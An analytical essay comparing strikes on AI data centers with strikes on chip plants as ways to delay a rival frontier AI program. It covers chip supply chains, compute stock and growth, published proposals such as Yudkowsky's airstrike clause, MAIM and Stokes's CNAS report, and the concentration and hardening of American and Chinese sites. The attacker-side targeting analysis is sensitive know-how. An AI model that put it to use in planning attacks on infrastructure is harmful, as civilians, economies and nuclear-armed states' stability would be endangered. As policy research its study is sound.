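# Striking AI data centers or chip plants: which would delay a frontier AI program more, and at what cost

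## Existing AI chips, new AI chips and how a frontier program uses them

A frontier AI program is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its day. It runs on compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply. A state that wanted to halt a rival's program by force could destroy the chips already at work in data centers, or it could destroy the plants that make new chips, which would leave the existing ones running. The delay from each attack would depend on how quickly the industry makes and installs replacements, and on what the program was doing with its chips when it lost them.

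### From silicon wafer to data center

An AI chip is a processor designed for the vast amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run a model. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022.

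AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading, so Epoch AI uses the H100 as a unit. For each type of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The calculation uses the chips' published specifications, and their actual performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

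Nvidia and most other AI chip designers own no factories, so they send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, in a fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The die and memory are then joined into one working unit in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its main version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The packaged chip goes into an accelerator, the accelerator into a server and the server into a data center rack, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes.

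Epoch AI's figures add up to about seven months from logic die to working chip, and anything from five to ten is plausible. Its study of supply constraints assumes that the logic die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before. The memory has to be on hand when packaging starts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that after the sale the buyer takes between half a quarter and two quarters to install the chip and switch it on, with about one quarter as the middle value. These figures are modeling assumptions, and Epoch AI treats them as uncertain ranges.

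An attack on data centers would take effect the same day, but an attack on chip plants would take months to have an effect because of this pipeline. If every logic fab stopped tomorrow, finished chips would keep shipping for about four months, and data centers would keep switching them on for some months after that.

The steps also differ in how much capacity could be diverted to AI from other products. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI's supply study. That left almost no packaging or memory to divert, while most advanced logic capacity served phones and other products, and a government or a rich enough customer could in principle divert some of it to AI.

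### Stock and flow

The stock is all the AI chips installed and working at a given time. The flow is the new AI chips the industry produces and installs per month or year. An attack on data centers removes stock and an attack on chip plants cuts flow, so comparing the two attacks depends on the ratio of stock to flow.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the compute the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

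A made-up industry growing at this pace might install 16 units of compute in one year, 40 in the next and 100 in the third. At the end of the third year, 156 units are in use, and 100 of them, or 64%, are less than a year old. If the same growth continues for many years, this share settles at 60%, because the stock at the end of each year is 2.5 times the stock at its start (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). If an industry installed the same amount every year and scrapped its chips after five years, the share would be 20%.

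A newer figure fits the example. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's total compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, so about 62% of it was less than a year old. Growth had been faster before, averaging 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to a January 2026 figure from Epoch AI. Chips less than a year old make up a smaller share of the number of chips than of compute, because each generation does more work per chip. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute they provided doubled.

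An individual program's chips can be newer still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from using 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later, so nearly four fifths of the capacity it was using at the end of 2025 had been added that year.

If a strike destroyed the entire stock of AI chips but left chip production untouched, new chips would restore the old total in about nine months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that chipmakers keep selling to the victim and that the new chips have buildings and electricity waiting for them, which is doubtful after an attack on data centers. It also leaves out the program's lost growth, since the stock would otherwise have doubled in those nine months.

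If an attack cut off the supply of new chips but spared existing ones, the program would keep all the chips it has but stop growing. Its chips would stay useful for quite a while. Epoch AI found that the median time from the release of a leading chip to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Developers abandon old chips partly because better ones have come out, and after a successful attack on the plants there would be fewer better ones to buy.

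### What a frontier program spends compute on

The most visible use is the training run that produces a new model. Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

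These runs need only a small part of the stock. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A program with only 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at a third of their rated speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about eighteen days. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a strike that destroyed nine tenths of them would still have left enough for a run of that size. The very largest models may take more computation.

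Experiments take a bigger share of compute than final training runs. Researchers try out many ideas at small and medium scale before they commit to a full run, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such work. Researchers need this compute because they cannot find out which of their ideas work without it (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*).

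AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do part of the research too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026. Agents use compute, just as experiments do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how the company divides its compute. In one week in July, AI-driven research took about 12% of all research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is thin evidence, especially because this use is growing so fast. Epoch AI found in October that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month.

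The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and inference, so if it had lost half its chips and stopped serving customers, its researchers could have gone on with roughly as much compute as before. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs slow down by moving compute out of capabilities research, whose share falls from 66% to 20% in a hypothetical example. A program under attack would do the reverse and move compute into capabilities research. A private company could not keep this up for long, because customers help pay for the chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A state determined to win a race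 might accept the lost revenue.

AI chips outside the frontier programs are also a reserve. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of the world's stock, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also concludes. A government could take over some of the rest and give it to its leading developer.

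### Better algorithms and effective compute

A program can also get more out of the chips it has. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes two ways to raise AI capabilities: using more compute and using more efficient algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so a program that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms on the same chips doubles its effective compute.

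Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve, and the answer greatly affects the value of a strike. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models on a single capability scale, compares their scores with the compute used to train them, and finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, estimates about three times less. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times less per year for 2023 to 2025. It also counts the later stages of training, and it measures how much compute developers need to match a capability level that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

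If a program loses five sixths of its chips, gets no new ones, and improves its algorithms sixfold a year, then after one year it can train the model it could have trained with all its chips just before the strike. At threefold a year it needs about twenty months, and at sixteenfold about eight.

All three figures understate the harm to the attacked program, because they assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace after most of the chips are gone. Algorithmic progress comes largely from experiments, which need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in its forecast, so slower growth in compute holds back capabilities both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

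Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, times research compute to the power 0.45. The formula roughly implies that, with labor unchanged, a program that lost half its research compute would keep about 73% of its pace, and one that lost 90% would keep about 35%. But AI agents also supply labor, and they run on chips, so losing chips can reduce labor too. In the extreme case, where agents did all the research and their number was proportional to the supply of chips, halving compute would halve the pace.

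Nobody outside the labs knows how close they are to that case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributes 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, since Anthropic was also adding research compute over the same period. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR describes its own reading of that evidence as significantly uncertain. Losing existing chips would set a lab back more if AI agents were doing a larger share of its research.

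### Five yardsticks

An attacker would have to weigh other factors besides delay. Strikes on data centers and strikes on chip plants can be compared on five criteria, each scored as good or bad from the attacker's point of view.

- Number of targets: a good score means that a handful of sites hold most of the rival's capacity, and a bad one that it lies scattered over hundreds.
- Hardening, which covers burying, reinforcing, spreading out or defending a site: the attacker scores well against exposed buildings without defenses, and badly where the owner has protected them or can do so in time.
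- Collateral damage, the harm to people, services and economies that are not the object of the strike: the score is good if the loss falls almost wholly on the AI program, and bad if hospitals, banks or the world's supply of phones and cars go down with it.
- Third-country location: it is good for the attacker if every site stands on the rival's own soil, and bad if some stand in a state that is neither the attacker nor the owner of the program, above all if that state is an ally.
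- Delay, the extra time the program needs to reach a given capability because of the strike: years would be a good score, and a few months that the rival can make up by shifting chips away from its customers would be a bad one.

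## Who has proposed strikes on AI infrastructure, and on which targets

Public proposals to use force against AI infrastructure go back to 2023. They differ on who should strike and why, but almost all of them target data centers.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike clause, 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought this was far too little and responded in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He expected a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so he called for an international ban. Under it, governments would close all large clusters of GPUs (the processors most AI runs on), cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. They would also track every GPU sold,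 with no exceptions for their own militaries.

Yudkowsky argued that the ban would have to be enforced against countries that stayed outside it. If such a country built a GPU cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said they should fear a violation of the ban more than a shooting war, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Yudkowsky's attackers would be states that had given up large training runs themselves, whereas later writers usually assume the attacker is a competitor in the race. The target would be one forbidden data center. His proposal involves chip plants only through the tracking of GPUs. If governments knew where every new chip went, the owner of a destroyed cluster would struggle to replace its chips.

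Readers disagreed over whether this was just a treaty with strong enforcement. A treaty normally binds only the states that sign it, but Yudkowsky would have its members attack a state that never signed. He argues that a dangerous cluster threatens everyone, regardless of who signed. That argument holds if he is right, or nearly right, about extinction. A reader who thinks the extinction risk is small or speculative has no reason to accept the airstrike clause, let alone the nuclear risk that comes with it.

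### Mutual assured AI malfunction, 2025

The best-known proposal since then is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) would endanger its rivals, because it might succeed and dominate them or might lose control of the system. Either danger gives the rivals a reason to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

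Their ladder of sabotage runs roughly as follows:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or on the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centers, which strategists call kinetic.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

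Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include physical attacks on data centers in their escalation ladder, though they think these will probably be unnecessary. They do not suggest bombing chip plants, which appear only on the second rung, where they mention that insiders could tamper with chip fabrication as well as with models and training data. Elsewhere they treat chip plants mainly as an American weakness, because the United States depends on Taiwan for its AI chips and might lose that supply in a war. They argue that it should build plants at home.

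"Superintelligence Strategy" also advises states to build large data centers far from cities. Cold War planners had a similar idea, called city avoidance, which kept missile silos away from population centers so that the silos could be attacked without attacking a city. Striking a remote data center would cause less collateral damage, which makes the threat to strike it more believable. The owner would give up some protection in exchange for a more stable standoff, and it is not obvious that an owner would want to. The advice also does less to limit the harm from strikes on power plants, which often supply homes and hospitals as well as a data center.

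*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by IAPS researcher Oscar Delaney, reconstructs the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore use force to stop it. In this forecast, they would launch cyberattacks on data centers or even kinetic strikes on the "compute and energy infrastructure" behind frontier training. Read loosely, that phrase could include chip plants.

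Deterrence requires several separate things to be true. A government has to believe that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival, and believe it early enough to act. It must be able to do serious damage to the project, and must prefer the likely retaliation to letting the project continue. If all of this is true, the government would attack, but the threat prevents the race only if the rival also foresees the attack and decides to hold back. A rival that expects sabotage could instead harden its data centers, hide its progress or work faster.

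### What Stokes wrote in 2026

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI* on August 27, 2026. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama White House and now helps run Indo-Pacific research at CNAS. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that reaches human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here, and asks what would then happen between the United States and China. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

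Stokes's summary makes nine recommendations, none of them a strike. The closest is a call for a simulated crisis, in which participants would work out under what circumstances, and by what means, Washington might act to keep Beijing from building AGI. He also calls for diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

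The report discusses strikes as an option for whichever state is behind. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also discusses bombing the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, quotes his view that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

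At an online event on September 3, Stokes went somewhat further, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Much of the press coverage missed that this was a call to plan for strikes, not to carry them out. The headline of Collins (2026) begins *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. An AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented the option as a proposal by the whole think tank. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) was more accurate.

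Parts of the report also weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. If he is right on both counts, Washington has less to fear from a Chinese AGI than MAIM's proponents assume, and there may be no single Chinese project to stop.

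In China, the news site Guancha reacted within a day of the event. Its article *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) calls the idea "utterly reckless" in its headline, quoting an American critic, the arms analyst William Hartung. The article concedes that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but argues that openly discussing strikes still poisons the atmosphere and that competition in technology does not justify war. Chinese state media also likened armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism, according to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). These press comments are little guide to how Beijing would respond to an actual attack, but they suggest that China would present its data centers as civilian property even if they were used heavily for frontier research.

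### Objections and replies

Most of the published criticism concerns MAIM, though much of it also applies to Stokes's scenario. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They defend MAIM as better than the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than calling it safe.

Nuclear deterrence rests on an act everyone can recognize, the use of a nuclear weapon, but AI capabilities rise by degrees, so it is hard to say which model, or which month, would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja look for the red line in what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls intelligence recursion, the point at which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. That is more definite than "superintelligence", but even the researchers who study Anthropic disagree about how much of its recent speed-up comes from AI. A foreign government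 would have to answer the same question from outside, and would risk war if it acted on its answer.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, measures MAIM against the usual conditions for deterrence. Each side must know which act is forbidden, be able to see whether the other is committing it, and expect a credible and timely response. Abecassis finds that MAIM falls short of these conditions and proposes clearer thresholds, better monitoring, and intervention before a runaway process begins. An earlier threshold leaves more time to act, but a strike would be harder to justify politically because the attacker would be bombing a program that had not yet done anything alarming.

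AGI programs are harder to detect than nuclear programs, which need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise. Beall's *DoD & AGI Preparedness* points out that dozens of sites in many countries already have all three and that the supply keeps growing. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. This is the central criticism in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a real breakthrough or attack over one that never happened. Stokes also allows that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable.

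MAIM's defenders answer that states can rely on espionage. Frontier labs employ thousands of people and have had weak security by the standards of weapons programs, so a determined intelligence service should learn a good deal about their work. This is plausible for now, but it makes MAIM depend on labs remaining easy to spy on, and the labs' own governments have strong reasons to prevent that.

Hartung warned that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states have less escalatory options and would try cyberattacks long before missiles. That does lower the risk, but it is a defense of sabotage in general and does little to justify physical strikes.

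*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US-China race, starting with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither side has to fear later retaliation. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. As a made-up example, suppose each side gets 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each side then gets more by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0), so both sabotage.

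If every act of sabotage also carries a penalty for the risk of war, holding back is better in both cases once that penalty exceeds 1. The penalty for a quiet cyberattack might be smaller than that, while the penalty for an airstrike on a nuclear-armed state is almost certainly larger, unless the attacker thinks it is about to lose everything. The dispute over strikes is largely about how bad war would be and how bad coming second would be, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

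MAIM is easiest to imagine working against a rival whose whole effort sits in one data center, but developers can spread training over several sites, and a government that expects an attack has a strong reason to make them do so. A final training run also needs only a small part of a program's chips, so to stop one, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the program's chips.

A strike that leaves the final training run possible can still slow the research that leads up to it, because that research needs far more compute than the run itself. But the attacker is then wearing down the rival's whole stock of chips rather than stopping a specific dangerous model, which takes more strikes and makes it harder to pass the attack off as limited.

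Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organization RAND, reject the premise that AI projects ought to stay vulnerable. They draw on the Cold War, as MAIM does, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would gain little and progress would continue. Under MAIM, a data center's vulnerability keeps its owner cautious, whereas Frelinger and Mueller think it tempts the other side to strike first. Both effects are real, and which one dominates probably depends on how quickly the leader could turn a lead into lasting power. Resilience looks wise if that would take years, but if it would take only weeks, a rival facing a program it cannot damage might go straight to the most extreme forms of escalation.

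### Why data centers and seldom chip plants

Yudkowsky, Stokes and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, all name data centers as the target for physical strikes, but none argues at length for choosing them over chip plants. Yudkowsky's choice follows from his aim of stopping a forbidden training run, which would continue if a chip plant were destroyed. Stokes's scenario is a Chinese AGI that already exists or is weeks away. A program that close to its goal has the chips it needs, and a strike on a chip plant would take months to cut its supply, which would be too late.

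MAIM, by contrast, is meant to discourage a race that may last for years. The supply of new chips matters more over that period, so attacks on chip plants should at least be compared with attacks on data centers. Geography may partly explain why that comparison is missing. The plants that supply the American program are largely in Taiwan, so China would have to attack a third place that it claims as its own territory, and the United States would be very unlikely to bomb its own supplier. An American strike on plants in China would carry much the same risk of war as a strike on data centers there.

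Proposals to destroy chip plants come from the debate about Taiwan. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades, to make the island less worth conquering. The targets would be Taiwan's own factories, and a delay to anyone's AI program would be a side effect.

Advocates of data center strikes have also said little about how long the pause would last. In a separate quantitative model of strikes, new chips could replace the whole stock in about nine months at the industry's current growth, even if a strike destroyed every existing chip. An attacker who wanted a longer pause would have to strike again or stop the new chips from arriving.

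## The data centers that hold American and Chinese AI chips

An attacker trying to destroy a rival's AI chips would first have to know how many sites hold them. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In late November 2026 its list had 99 sites worldwide, most of them in the United States. Together they have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

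### How concentrated American compute is

The table lists the five largest sites, all American, and two large Chinese ones. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for the Chinese sites come from its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026).

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
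| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |

The top five hold 28% of the power on the list. None of the next five can be bigger than the fifth, so the ten largest hold at most 48%, and about a third or more based on simple averages. Single entries are less certain than these totals. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. In early November it ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

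The list also covers only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the tracked sites hold 46% of it, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it has trouble finding those below 100 MW. In September, the 86 sites then tracked held an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since raised the share by only two points, partly because the world total also grew.

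Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute totaled about 16 million working H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the past year's growth rate, it would now be roughly 40 million. On that estimate, Colossus 2 holds about 4% of the total, the five largest data centers hold about 12%, and the ten largest hold at most 22%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google owning about a quarter. If all American companies own 80%, half of their compute is about 16 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the total for every site on Epoch AI's list. So half of American compute is probably in 50 to 100 sites. The number could be as low as 20 if the list covers much more of the world's compute than Epoch AI thinks, or well over 100 if it covers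 much less.

A single AI program's computing power is more concentrated than the country's. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle as a joint Anthropic-Amazon site. If Anthropic can use all of it, and the company's total compute has grown two and a half to four times since the end of 2025, the campus supplies roughly a fifth or a quarter of what Anthropic uses. Anthropic also rents compute from Google, and Epoch AI names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large site. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The contracts are often secret, so an outsider who knows where the chips are may still not know whose models they run.

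The largest site's compute has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The world total grew at close to that pace for most of the period, so the largest site's share of it has changed little. The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 would total 9.1 GW, more than twice today's top five, and the biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, would reach almost 2.3 GW. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, think defense planners will have to protect such campuses as strategic assets if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen of them.

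### China's smaller sites and uncertain share

China has no data center on this scale. Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye searched China's main data center hubs for Epoch AI and studied Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, most closely. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), they estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, Horinger has about 5.5% of the compute of Colossus 2.

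China's total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an official Chinese figure of 788 exaflops (788 × 10^18 operations per second) at 16-bit precision in June 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at that precision, so the official total equals about 800,000 H100s, which is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate.

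Other estimates are almost three times as high. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share at about 15%, and Tao cites an Epoch AI estimate of about the same. A figure derived from Zakaria and Corvino is roughly 14%.

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Epoch AI's 5% leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which may be large. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis, show more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Depending on the chip generation, that much power would run 1 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, at least as many as Epoch AI credited to Chinese owners at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites an earlier, very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and doubts that smuggling could nearly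 close the gap with the American companies.

The Russian news site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that China has remote access to rented chips equivalent to one million H100s in 2026 and will have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026).

A very rough sum puts the compute available to Chinese developers at 10% to 12% of the world's total. If Chinese companies still own 5% of a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, they own two million. Smuggled chips would add one to 1.8 million, and rented chips another million. An estimate of 14% is therefore not absurd for the compute Chinese developers can use, though it is probably too high for the chips located in China. Strikes on Chinese soil would leave the rented million running in other countries.

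Huawei is now China's largest source of AI compute by rated speed, but its chips may perform below their ratings in practice.

Nobody outside China can say with confidence how many sites hold this compute. Chinese authorities publish fewer construction documents than American authorities do, and Epoch AI anonymizes and rounds the data it releases on Chinese clusters. Government counts mix AI sites with ordinary ones. For example, *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) lists 14 national supercomputing centers, 633 large data centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023.

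If China owns two million H100-equivalents and no site holds much more than 80,000 to 100,000, half of the total must be spread across at least ten or twelve sites. Most sites are smaller, so several dozen is more likely, and smuggled chips would raise the number further. On the same assumption, Horinger would have about 4% of Chinese-owned compute, close to Colossus 2's share of American compute. China's stock is far smaller than America's, but it does not seem much easier to hit.

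Chinese compute also takes up more room. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba's site at Zhangbei uses the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules. That would give it well under half the compute of Horinger, which has the same power capacity. An attacker would therefore have to destroy more buildings in China than in the United States to eliminate the same amount of compute. Power capacity, which analysts can estimate from satellite images, also exaggerates what China can do with its data centers.

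### Why a campus is more than one target

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center, or site, if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually within about 10 km, even if no network connects them.

The number of buildings is therefore well above the number of sites. Each building at Stargate Abilene can draw around 147 MW, including overhead. If every building were that large, the 99 sites would have about 140 buildings, and most AI data center buildings are smaller. Companies also open buildings one at a time. As new buildings entered service, Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 by August 2026, and Huawei is constructing another building there for 2028. A strike on a growing campus would hit some buildings full of chips, some empty ones and some still under construction.

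A large campus usually has a grid connection and backup generators, and some have their own gas plants. Losing one source of power may stop part of the work or none of it. Chips that survive an outage can run again once power returns, so the delay might last only as long as the repairs.

Ownership is just as mixed. One company may build the data center, another own the chips and a third rent them, with outside investors or lenders holding a stake. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some of SpaceXAI's data centers have joint owners and that Meta's Hyperion will too. Most frontier developers rent from cloud companies, whose other customers may run work in the same halls. Competitors' data centers can also be near each other. Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the same area as Meta's Prometheus site. An attack meant for one AI program could easily damage companies unconnected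 to it.

Under Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land. At that rate, the 99 tracked sites cost about $600 billion.

### Burying, reinforcing and defending data centers

Almost all of these sites are ordinary industrial buildings above ground. Their owners could protect them better, and the cost figures suggest they could afford to. Chips and networks account for two thirds of a data center's cost, so even if building underground doubled the cost of construction, the whole project would cost only about a third more.

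Time is the bigger obstacle to putting data centers underground. An existing data center can't be moved there, and even one above ground takes up to two years to build. But at current growth, about 60% of compute is less than a year old. A developer that installed all its new chips underground would therefore have most of its compute there a year after the first underground site opened. It would have to plan this two or three years ahead and accept slower growth if tunneling could not keep up with chip deliveries.

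Burying a data center also protects only part of the system, because electricity has to come in and heat has to get out, about a gigawatt of it for every gigawatt of computing.

Reinforcing walls and roofs is quicker, and owners can do some of it on buildings already in use. It helps most against small weapons and fragments. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforcement alongside underground construction, drone jamming and air defense. It describes all of them as costly and says they probably would not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones, or keep a site running if it lost outside power.

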